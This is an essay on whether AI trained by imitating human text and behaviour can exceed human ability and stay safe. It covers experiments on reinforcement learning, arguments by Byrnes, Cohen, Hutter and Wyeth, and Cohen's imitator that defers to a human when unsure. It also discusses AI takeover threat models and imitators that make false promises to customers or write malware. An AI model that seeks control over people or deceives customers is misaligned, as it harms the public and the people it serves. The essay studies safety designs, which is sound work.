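| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |

On the AIME, the method also produced more answers that got stuck in repetition or never reached a conclusion. Making a base model's likely answers even more likely apparently isn't enough when those answers are wrong.

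Zhang and colleagues then ran the base model and the trained model together on 120 AIME problems. When the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, they let the base model write. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but this recovered 90.5% of its improvement over the base model. Just starting the base model's answers with the word "Alright" recovered 35%. Each token from the trained model affects everything after it, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

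This supports Byrnes somewhat, because a model trained only by prediction produced 96% of the text. But it couldn't produce the other 4% by itself, and that 4% nearly doubled its score.

In all of these experiments, the base model could solve the problems at least sometimes. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied problems that the base model couldn't solve. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which each step replaces a string of letters with a shorter one, such as "dff" with "b". The model had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and the harder problems were too long to finish one step at a time within the space allowed. After pretraining, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.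 It had begun to combine several steps into one, for example by going straight from "bae" to "a", which the pretraining data had never shown.

The researchers also tried having the model imitate its own successful attempts. The model learned faster this way at first, but then stopped improving. An imitator copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm, whereas GRPO also discourages whatever is common in failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with a 4-billion-parameter language model that had to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found shortcuts in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 before. All these shortcuts combine steps the model could already take, so the experiments don't show reinforcement learning creating a skill from nothing.

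Shen and colleagues saw both effects in models they had pretrained on human chess games. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong moves. Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning were better at puzzles after it. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew.

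Ordinary reinforcement learning can still run into the limit that Yue and colleagues described. When Cai and colleagues applied it to five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by half a percentage point on average. They then trained the models to imitate a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability, applied more reinforcement learning, and repeated both steps for three rounds. The share rose to 9.8 percentage points above the base models' share. A few demonstrations had let the models solve some previously hopeless problems often enough to earn rewards. *Frontier Learning* (2026) instead adjusts task difficulty as the model improves. On one of its puzzles, this method reached 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baselines, which had stopped improving.

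A survey from early 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly improves selection on tasks where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's abilities. The later experiments fit this fairly well. They suggest that "almost entirely" is too strong for models that have had a lot of well-chosen reinforcement learning, although pretraining still supplies most of the component skills.

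None of these experiments settles the matter for the largest models. They used models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, tested them mostly on mathematics and puzzles, and trained them much less than a leading laboratory can afford to. Cursor, working closer to commercial scale, reports that its coding agent kept improving as the company added reinforcement learning to an unchanged pretrained model, with the largest improvement on difficult tasks.

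### How closely do the models behave like people?

A model can learn nearly all its abilities from human text and still imitate people poorly. Companies and social scientists would like to use language models in place of survey respondents, so researchers have tested the models on the same experiments as human subjects. Models reproduce some patterns of human thinking but not others, and a model that matches the average person may still fail to reproduce how much people differ.

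In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested what people choose to do when nobody gives them a goal, which most of these studies leave out. They used data from 175 people who had played a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, a player picked one of six potions to attempt and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes contained parts of others, so learning an easy one could help with a hard one. Players got no extra money or course credit for learning recipes, and they didn't know there would be a test at the end.

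The researchers ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur 50 times each on a text version of the game. People gradually explored, learned to make different potions and differed a good deal from one another. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept using it, or did surprisingly badly. Repeated runs of the same model were much alike. No model fully matched the human results. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a university student taking part in the study, helped only a little. GPT-5.4 also differed from people when it played the original game on a screen.

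Centaur is the most relevant of the five because its developers trained it further on data from psychology experiments, specifically to predict what people do. They claimed that it predicts human behaviour better than models psychologists designed for particular tasks, but critics have disputed this. It too diverged from people in the potion game, and it often needed several tries to choose one of the available options.

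The potion game is also a harder test than predicting a person's next choice. A model that predicts a choice is usually given what the real person has done so far. In the game, the model was given its own earlier choices, so a small departure from human behaviour could lead to situations that no human player would have reached. A system like Cohen's would also have to build on its own earlier choices whenever it acted without the household.

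The study is mostly limited to one small game, although Molinaro and colleagues checked their conclusions on a second task. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and the general-purpose models had been trained to be useful assistants, which may have made them less like people than their base models were. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect in mathematics, where their base model began 16 answers to the same problem in 15.6 different ways on average, and the model trained by reinforcement learning in only 3.2. Similarly, a model trained on the shop's star ratings might offer everyone a refund, whereas an imitator would keep the employees' mix of responses.

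Still, the potion game matters for the proposal because people who leave an imitation to work for a long time have to rely on it to choose intermediate goals as a person would. On this evidence, today's models don't do that reliably, even when they can write and reason well enough to replace a person in other ways.

### What came first

The first general-purpose AI was a broad but imperfect imitator of human writing. Nobody built the system Cohen had proposed, which would accurately imitate particular people and consult a recorded household when it was unsure. Developers added goal-directed training within a few years and then rapidly increased it.

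Cohen was right that a useful predictor of people could arrive before a capable general agent. Goal-directed training succeeded first where Dai expected, in mathematics and programming, which have clear scores and require little knowledge of individual people. In practice, the imitator became the first stage in building the agent, though Cohen and Dai had mostly pictured two teams building separate systems. Cursor, for example, didn't have to pretrain a model because it could take Moonshot's and add reinforcement learning.

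This changes Cohen's count of learning steps, because if both teams can start from the same pretrained model, they have already shared most of the work of learning about people. The reckless team still needs $d$ more steps to turn the model into a dangerous agent, and the careful team needs $e$ more steps to turn it from a rough mixture of writers into an imitation accurate enough to trust. With equal compute, the careful team's lead is $d - e$, which is negative if accurate imitation is the harder problem. Neither team has finished, so we can't tell from the order in which language models developed whether $d$ or $e$ is larger. But since 2024 the leading companies have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, which mainly reduces $d$.

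## Can AI go beyond human ability by imitation alone?

Developers could rely on imitation for longer if it can produce AI much more capable than people, since they wouldn't need goal-directed training to get there. If imitators stop improving near the level of skilled people, the imitation stage will last only until someone wants more capable AI, as companies already do in programming and mathematics. Such a ceiling wouldn't directly defeat Cohen's plan, which needs only human-level imitators. But it would give other developers a reason to add goal-directed training, which would limit how long the careful team has to use its lead.

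Imitators can outdo the people they copy in several ways without any change to the training objective.

### More copies, running faster

An imitation that is no cleverer than a person can still run faster and in many copies. In a 2025 discussion with Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, Byrnes asked why, if people could build a faithful copy of some capable adult, they shouldn't run a million copies at 100 times human speed to solve the problems of AI safety. Together, the copies would do 100 million years of human work in one calendar year.

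Wyeth doubted that an AI copy of a person would stay faithful for the equivalent of a thousand years. No human has lived that long, so it isn't clear what the right behaviour would be. Many short runs in parallel would avoid this problem, but Wyeth expected them to be much less capable than systems that are easier to build.

Many short runs also can't replace one long run on every task. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes imagined hiring competent adults from a century before linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and asking them to invent it. Each works for one hour and leaves notes for the next. Byrnes thought they would fail however many took part, because the concepts depend on one another and take much longer than an hour to absorb, so nobody would get far enough into the notes to add to them. For work like this, how long one AI copy can keep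 learning matters more than how many copies there are. Cohen's household imitators could have the same problem if they can read only the recent part of their record.

### Averaging out mistakes

An imitator can also make fewer mistakes than the people it imitates. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the written record of each game, character by character, without being told the rules or shown the board. At a temperature close to zero, the models nearly always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability. In this setting, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, but the third did not exceed the players it had learned from.

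Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each 10% of the time. A faithful imitator also plays the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of $\tau$ makes each move's probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.5$, the best move's probability becomes

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.73$$

and near zero it is almost 1. This amounts to a majority vote among the players. It works only if they make different mistakes: if half of them fall for the same trap, the low-temperature imitator falls for it every time.

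Zhang and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature was necessary in their setting, where each player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. A faithful imitator's average result is then the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's. They suggested that the third model failed to improve because blunders explain most of the gap between 1000-rated and 1500-rated players, but not the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Moves in the stronger players' games did vary less. They also stressed that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts couldn't.

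A low-temperature imitator no longer copies anyone exactly, but it stays fairly close to human behaviour. In the example, it always plays a move that people play 40% of the time. People commonly make each of these choices, although a long series of them might be very unusual.

### Pooling what different people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a larger effect with made-up facts. They trained a small language model, GPT-2, on text from simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were spread over many answers, so the true answer was usually the most common one.

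Real people often share misconceptions, which voting can't remove. But people also write more about what they know, and an imitator can benefit from this even without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 50% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each would score 70% on an equal mix of the two. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that faithfully imitates their combined text will get 86% of questions right in each field (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). If both had written equally about everything, the model would score 70%.

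A model can also combine facts that no single person knew together. One writer might know which country a town is in, and another might know that country's currency. A model that has learned both facts in a form that lets it connect them could name the town's currency, although neither writer could. Abreu and colleagues call this skill generalization. Their framework leaves out skill discovery, in which a model acquires an ability that none of its sources had.

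This kind of pooling already makes language models superhuman in breadth, since no one person knows as much law, chemistry and medieval history as they do. It could probably also lead to some discoveries where the necessary knowledge exists in separate fields and nobody has combined it. It is harder to see how pooling would lead to discoveries that depend on knowledge nobody has yet.

Some methods that are called imitation outperform their demonstrators but add another objective. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a learner that beats its demonstrator by combining imitation with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. According to the paper, this works partly because seeking novelty happens to fit the real aim of the tasks. The bonus is an extra objective, so the result doesn't show what imitation can do alone.

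### Copying a person who has assistants

Christiano's idea of imitating a person with AI assistants might go further than pooling, because developers can repeat it. Suppose a person splits a question into ten parts, gives each part to an imitation that thinks for the equivalent of an hour, and spends another hour combining the answers, for a total of 11 hours of thought. Developers then train a new imitator to give the team's answers directly, and use ten copies of it as the assistants in the next round. Each of the new team's answers reflects 111 hours of thought, and one more round gives 1,111.

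This sum depends on the assumptions that every question can be divided up and that copying loses nothing. The linear algebra example casts doubt on the first. Byrnes disputed the second when Wyeth proposed a plan of this kind. People and capable assistants learn as they work, but Byrnes thought an imitator would copy only what they could do when they were recorded. Each round of copying would then greatly reduce capability, because the new imitator could not keep learning as its teachers did.

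### Byrnes's two-way argument

In February 2026, Byrnes set out his general case against a long imitation stage. He begins with an AI that could, without help, found and run innovative companies for years or invent new scientific paradigms. Random actions would essentially never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice: consequentialism, by which he means that the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, and imitation of people who already know what to do.

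Byrnes argues that imitation can't go far beyond its data. Humans, by contrast, invented language, science and industry without examples to copy, using the same brain design they had in the Pleistocene. He attributes this to consequentialism in the brain, in the form of reinforcement learning and planning.

This leaves two possibilities. Language models may keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, in which case they will never become superintelligent (far more capable than the best people), and someone will eventually build a different kind of AI that does. Alternatively, someone may modify language models to go far beyond human data, which Byrnes thinks requires the full power of consequentialism. He expects the first, but goal-directed AI follows either way, because AI that can invent new industries would be so valuable that researchers will keep trying to build it.

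A commenter objected that humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans would invent things too. Byrnes agreed that language models capture deep knowledge, but replied that they have nothing like people's ability to keep learning over months and years. This narrower claim is about what developers can train in practice, and it doesn't show that imitation has a ceiling in principle.

Byrnes's claim that there are only two explanations is also open to question. Another commenter pointed out that people learn a lot from random observations that surprise them, which is neither copying nor, seemingly, a dangerous pursuit of goals. Byrnes could answer that such learning won't build a new science unless something directs it, as he argues with a thought experiment.

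### The sealed box

Imagine sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world, and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. A human civilization in the box would have produced new sciences, each building on earlier ones. Could the models do the same?

Human-imitating AIs might store their discoveries as text and read it when needed. Byrnes doesn't think this would work. He predicts that if developers trained a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then gave it linear algebra textbooks, it could not extend the subject. In March 2026 he noted that nobody had tried this experiment.

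Alternatively, the models' weights (their parameters) could keep changing as they learned. There would then have to be a way to select which new ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right to them, Byrnes expects errors to build up until the whole system went badly wrong. The selection would therefore have to depend on whether ideas worked, which he regards as a consequentialist objective. Human text would also make up a shrinking share of what the models had learned from. If each century added as much training as the original human text had provided, the human share would be 1/11, or about 9%, after ten centuries.

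One commenter replied that developers could keep training the models on good character throughout, so that this influence never disappeared. The thought experiment doesn't rule this out, but developers would have to do it deliberately, and nobody knows what share of the training it would have to make up.

The inference from selection to goals is weaker than Byrnes suggests. A proof checker can select correct proofs without anyone in the box having plans for the outside world. Training the imitators on the checker's results would still be reinforcement learning, so they would no longer be pure imitators, but that doesn't settle how broadly goal-directed they would become. Byrnes has a stronger case that a closed group of imitators needs some check on its ideas beyond how human they sound.

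### Can a system learn by imitation how people learn?

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that most current AI systems lack this ability, and that a language model generally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Byrnes and Wyeth agreed that current language models have this limitation but disagreed about whether better imitation could fix it.

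Byrnes proposed a test using AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess by playing against itself. Researchers would train AlphaZero until its chess rating reached 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stop. They would train an ordinary neural network on the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement from 0 to 2500, freeze the network's weights, and have it continue the improvement. The test would show whether the network could reach 3500, as AlphaZero would if it kept training.

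Byrnes felt very strongly that AI wouldn't go beyond human ability by imitation alone. An imitating network could easily copy AlphaZero at any one moment, but it would also have to reproduce how millions of further games would change AlphaZero. He thought people go from confusion to expertise by a similar process, and that an imitator couldn't reproduce that either.

Wyeth first agreed that the test would fail, but after learning that Byrnes had meant to include future imitation methods, said it would succeed. The imitator would need access to the same chess simulator and would have to play about as many games as AlphaZero, but it wouldn't need the same search and training procedure. Wyeth saw no principled reason why an imitator couldn't learn to run a learning algorithm. An imitation of a person would then learn new things because the person would, and in the same way.

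In the same exchange, though, Wyeth accepted that developers would first need a great continual learning algorithm. Wyeth also agreed with Byrnes's description of the proposal as a search, in which developers write down a large family of learning algorithms and imitation finds the one whose behaviour matches Joe's. This description makes the proposal more plausible, but accepting it concedes a good deal to Byrnes on timing, because once someone invents the continual learning algorithm, a less careful developer could immediately use it for reinforcement learning. Wyeth expected the obstacles to be very similar for both kinds of system, and acknowledged that language models might begin improving themselves before faithful imitation became feasible.

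Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) gives his technical reason. He imagines an imitator that watches a reinforcement learner get better at the video game Breakout over a million steps. With unlimited computation, Solomonoff induction would succeed at this, because the learner's own algorithm is among the explanations it covers. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can only converge on the closest match to that algorithm that a transformer can represent. Its weights are then frozen, so it has to represent the learner's weight changes over all those steps in its temporary internal activity.

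Several commenters thought the problem came from transformers rather than from imitation. Information passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another before the model writes something down. A network with a large lasting memory might do better. Others pointed out that a model can already write notes and read them back, which allows many more steps. Byrnes replied that a model with fixed weights starts fresh each time it reads its own notes, and if it doesn't understand the textbook, it won't understand the notes.

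The experimental evidence is thin. Some researchers have trained transformers on records of reinforcement learners improving, hoping the transformers would learn how to improve. Byrnes said that in the papers he had read, the transformers learned what the reinforcement learners had discovered, sometimes faster, but never clearly found something better. One commenter offered a graph as a counterexample but later agreed that this was a misreading. Another reported that a small network, trained to imitate a simple strategy for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, kept learning successfully up to the 100th step. That goes beyond the demonstrations, but the task is much simpler than inventing a field such as linear algebra.

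### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error.

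Few people had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had still put the date at 2035. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compared the proof to "Move 37", a move by AlphaGo that astonished professional Go players.

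AI can therefore do mathematics that generations of the best human mathematicians had failed to do. Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz reproduces, also describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogy in the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

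The proof is hard to reconcile with part of Byrnes's position. In March he argued that language models fail when they must handle many interconnected ideas absent from their training data, and that mathematicians agreed the models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frameworks. But the proof seems to have required a long series of new, interdependent steps. If Claude's weights stayed fixed during those weeks, as they normally do once a model is in use, then written notes and long reasoning can achieve more than Byrnes suggested. The proof's size somewhat exaggerates how much of it is new. The code builds directly only on Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, so many of the 17 million lines presumably formalize known number theory. Alpöge also expects others to simplify the argument massively.

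The proof doesn't settle the sealed-box question, because a person supplied the direction, the work took weeks rather than centuries, and it relied partly on established methods that Claude could have learned from human papers. Byrnes claimed only that language models couldn't keep building one new field on another by themselves, which leaves open that they could take an impressive step beyond existing knowledge.

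It is also poor evidence that imitation alone can go this far. Models like Claude have had reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems as well as pretraining, and Lean checks their answers in the same way while they work. When a commenter brought up an earlier system that used Lean, Byrnes pointed out that people had done mathematics for a very long time without a proof assistant to check their work.

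The role of checking is clearer in an earlier result, an August 2026 paper on the zeros of the same function. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and the verification, while a human posed the problem and guided the investigation. The proportion of zeros proved to lie where Riemann expected rose from 41.6% to 67.2%. All 650 ideas from the first round failed. In the second, about 60 copies of the model worked under a coordinator, running thousands of commands and writing hundreds of small programs. The result came from a model with goal-directed training that could test its ideas hundreds of times. An imitator might learn to work this way, since human mathematicians also try ideas and discard them, but nobody has shown that a base model could do the same.

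A fair test would give a base model the same tools, human guidance and computing time, and compare the theorems it proved. Without such a test, AI's mathematical results in 2026 fit the second of Byrnes's possibilities, in which developers modify language models to go beyond human data, at least as well as they fit the view that imitation has no limit. Byrnes had thought the other possibility more likely. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, pure imitation will be replaced first in work with reliable tests, and may last longest where people's judgement is the only standard.

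## Why would an accurate imitation of a human be safe?

The simplest reason to expect an imitation of a person to be safe is that people don't do the things that AI researchers fear most. Cohen and Hutter argue from the premises that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it very likely wouldn't do this.

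This argument should get stronger with more training, because training makes an imitator harder to tell from a person, whereas it makes a goal-directed system better at pursuing its goal, even if that goal is slightly wrong. Cohen and Hutter therefore expect anyone who predicts extinction from imitators to justify every step of the story. They answer six such stories, most of which involve an inner planner that takes over the imitator.

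The conclusion only covers extinction that follows a takeover. People commit fraud, give bad medical advice and start wars, and a faithful imitation of them might too. The argument doesn't cover misuse either. A criminal could ask an imitation of a skilled programmer to write malware, and the imitation might do so as readily as some programmers would.

In a 2024 comment on a preprint by Cohen and Hutter, Matthew Barnett agreed that imitators were probably safe, but mainly because he doubted that imitation would make them powerful enough to be dangerous. He disagreed with the preprint's use of history. He argued that no human has gained total control because nobody has had the ability, so there is no evidence about what a person with that ability would do. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. Vasco Grilo, who had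 shared the preprint, replied that people usually gain power gradually and have less and less reason to take risks for more of it, and that a good imitator would behave the same way.

Barnett's objection is strongest for imitators with powers that no person has had. For an imitator that does ordinary work at a keyboard, it doesn't much matter why people have never taken over the world. The recordings contain no takeovers, so an imitator that attempted one would be departing from them. But this argument depends on the imitator being accurate, which is hard to maintain over a long series of actions.

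### How small errors grow

Suppose the shop's imitator wrongly tells a customer that the kettle has a ten-year guarantee, and the customer writes back to claim on it. No employee ever made that mistake, so the shop's files contain no reply to such a letter. This makes the imitator more likely to make another mistake, a problem researchers call compounding error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can lead to a situation that no demonstration covered.

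Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step in familiar situations, and $T$ the number of steps. If the imitator recovers from every mistake immediately, the expected number of bad steps is $\varepsilon T$. If one mistake makes every later step bad too, the expected number is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ while $\varepsilon T$ is small. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.001, the expected number of bad steps over 100 steps is 0.1 with recovery and about 4.9 without. Over 1,000 steps, it is 1 with recovery and about 368 without.

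Quadratic growth isn't inevitable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied imitators that train on log-probabilities, as behaviour cloning normally does, and use the same parameters at every step. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, such an imitator's losses grow at most in proportion to the length of the task. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, their imitators did no worse on longer tasks. But people vary what they do, and Foster and colleagues proved that with such demonstrators, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case unless the imitator can recover from its mistakes.

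Imitation can be harder for robots because they choose forces and angles, which vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that their errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system is stable. Cohen's household is easier to imitate because it only presses keys.

Earlier mistakes can also act as bad examples for a language model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was almost always right on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the answers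 contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn, and larger models were no less susceptible.

Sinha and colleagues suspect this comes from training models to predict likely text, since a list with several mistakes will probably contain more. The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same family could keep a written count going when they only had to add 1 each time.

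Reasoning models did not have this problem in Sinha and colleagues' tests, so the remedy has come largely from reinforcement learning, the kind of training Cohen wanted to avoid. An imitator could perhaps learn the same habit from recordings that show people checking their work.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Another remedy is for a person to show the imitator what to do in the situations it reaches. Most theoretical work on this assumes that the system can start again after a mistake. But in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) studied an imitator that can never start again, and that starts with no information about the human except a list of candidate policies. It can hand any decision back to the human, and it does so less often as it learns.

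Cohen's 2019 design decided when to ask by estimating how much it would learn from the answer. The 2022 design relies on disagreement among the candidates. Each candidate has a weight, which is the probability that it is the human's true policy, given everything the human has chosen so far. Before each action, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the candidates by weight.
2. It keeps each candidate whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. The developers choose $\alpha$, a small number.
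3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability, and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the human, whose choice it then carries out.

In the cracked kettle example, suppose there are only two candidate policies. The honest one never falsely promises that the money will arrive within the hour, and the rash one does so 20% of the time.

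| Reply | Honest policy | Rash policy | Imitator acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Replacement | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| False promise | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ask an employee | – | – | 0.2 |

If the employees are honest, customers get a refund 64% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7), a replacement 36% of the time, and never a false promise. An imitator that averaged the two candidates would make a false promise 10% of the time.

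Each time an employee answers with a refund, the odds in favour of the honest policy are multiplied by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. A replacement doesn't change the odds because both candidates give it the same probability. If the candidates start with equal weight and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the imitator drops the rash policy after 14 refunds, when the odds pass 99 to 1. This takes about 20 questions, spread over about 100 complaints, after which the imitator stops sending questions to employees.

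If the employees are rash, their first false promise rules out the honest policy. But there is about a 0.9% chance that 14 refunds come before any false promise, in which case the imitator permanently discards the correct policy. That mistake is harmless here because it makes the imitator more honest than the employees, but in general it could be dangerous.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of ever discarding the human's true policy, $\pi^d$, is at most $\alpha / w(\pi^d)$, where $w(\pi^d)$ is the policy's starting weight. In the kettle example, this upper limit is 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

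As long as the human's true policy is still among the remaining candidates, the imitator acting alone never gives an action more probability than the human would. If $\theta$ is the chance that the imitator asks the human to choose, the total probability of an action, including the times when the human chooses it, is at most $1+\theta$ times what it would be with the human in charge. Anything the human would never do therefore has zero probability. For things the human would do only rarely, the factors of $1+\theta$ multiply from step to step, so the guarantee is only useful if the imitator stops asking fairly soon.

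The main theorem turns this into a limit on the probability of any bad event. Let $p$ be the probability that the event happens within $t$ steps if the human makes every decision. With the imitator running, the probability that the event happens and the true policy is never discarded is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,p} \;-\; 3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^{3}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right)$$

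and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The limit approaches zero as $p$ does, although very slowly. The same $s$ also limits the questions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right] \le s$$

The sum stays finite however long the imitator runs, so the chance of asking must shrink towards zero. The imitator may still ask infinitely many questions, but less and less often.

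Both limits are extremely loose. In the kettle example, $s$ is 3 × 100³ × 60, or 180 million, while the actual sum of $\theta^3$ is about 0.8. Over 100 complaints, the main theorem gives a limit below 100% only for events that the employees would cause with probability below about $10^{-5283}$. The method is therefore more promising than the theorem's numbers.

A small simulation by Cohen and colleagues supports the method. In it, a travel agent picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. The clients quit if it becomes clear that their tastes are being ignored. There were about half a million candidate policies. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times while handling roughly 12,000 recommendations, and no client ever quit.

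In the theorem, extra caution greatly increases $s$. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller cuts the limit on the probability of discarding the true policy to a tenth, but multiplies $s$ by a thousand. If the true policy starts with a small weight, $\alpha$ has to be smaller still, and $s$ then grows with roughly the fourth power of $1/w(\pi^d)$. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the human could make all the decisions at first, which would usually raise the true policy's weight before the imitator takes over.

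### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires the human's true policy to be one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. If the true policy is missing, the remaining candidates may all prescribe the same action even though no employee would take it, and the imitator will then take it without asking.

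The imitator also needs enough computing power to keep track of every candidate. This was easy in the travel agent example, where each candidate policy was a list of 12 numbers. For a policy as complicated as a person's, there are far too many candidates for any real computer to track. Allowing only fast programs as candidates makes the imitator computable in theory, but running it would still take far too much computation.

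The main theorem also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. Customers who know that a machine wrote the letter may answer differently, which could lead to situations the employees would never have faced.

Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that in general a system must either ask for help constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It also gave an algorithm that does better if the human's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. Over time, the algorithm's rate of asking goes to zero, and so does the total chance of catastrophe that it adds to the human's own. The algorithm doesn't have to compute a weight for every candidate,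 but we don't know whether human behaviour at a computer belongs to such a family.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes an imitator that compares its choices with those of a few other policies that fit the human records equally well, and stops as soon as one disagrees. The guarantee weakens gradually if no candidate policy matches the human exactly. To use the imitator in a new environment, developers need recordings of the situations the human got into there, but not of the human's actions. The guarantee counts only the harm done before the imitator stops. That makes sense when stopping is safe, as when a self-driving car can pull over in a blizzard, but less so when the car is halfway through overtaking a lorry.

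### The robot that learns to fail

Christiano's objection in Arbital's *Against mimicry* is about machines that can't do what the human does. In his example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about three seconds in 95% of attempts, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does.

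A robot that always fails does the same thing as the person one time in twenty. A robot that always stacks slowly never does, because the person never takes ten seconds. If the robot's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, constant failure scores

$$1 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.05} = \ln 20 \approx 3.0 \text{ nats}$$

If the robot stacks slowly even occasionally, the divergence is infinite, because the person gives that action zero probability. The robot's best imitation by this measure is therefore to fail every time.

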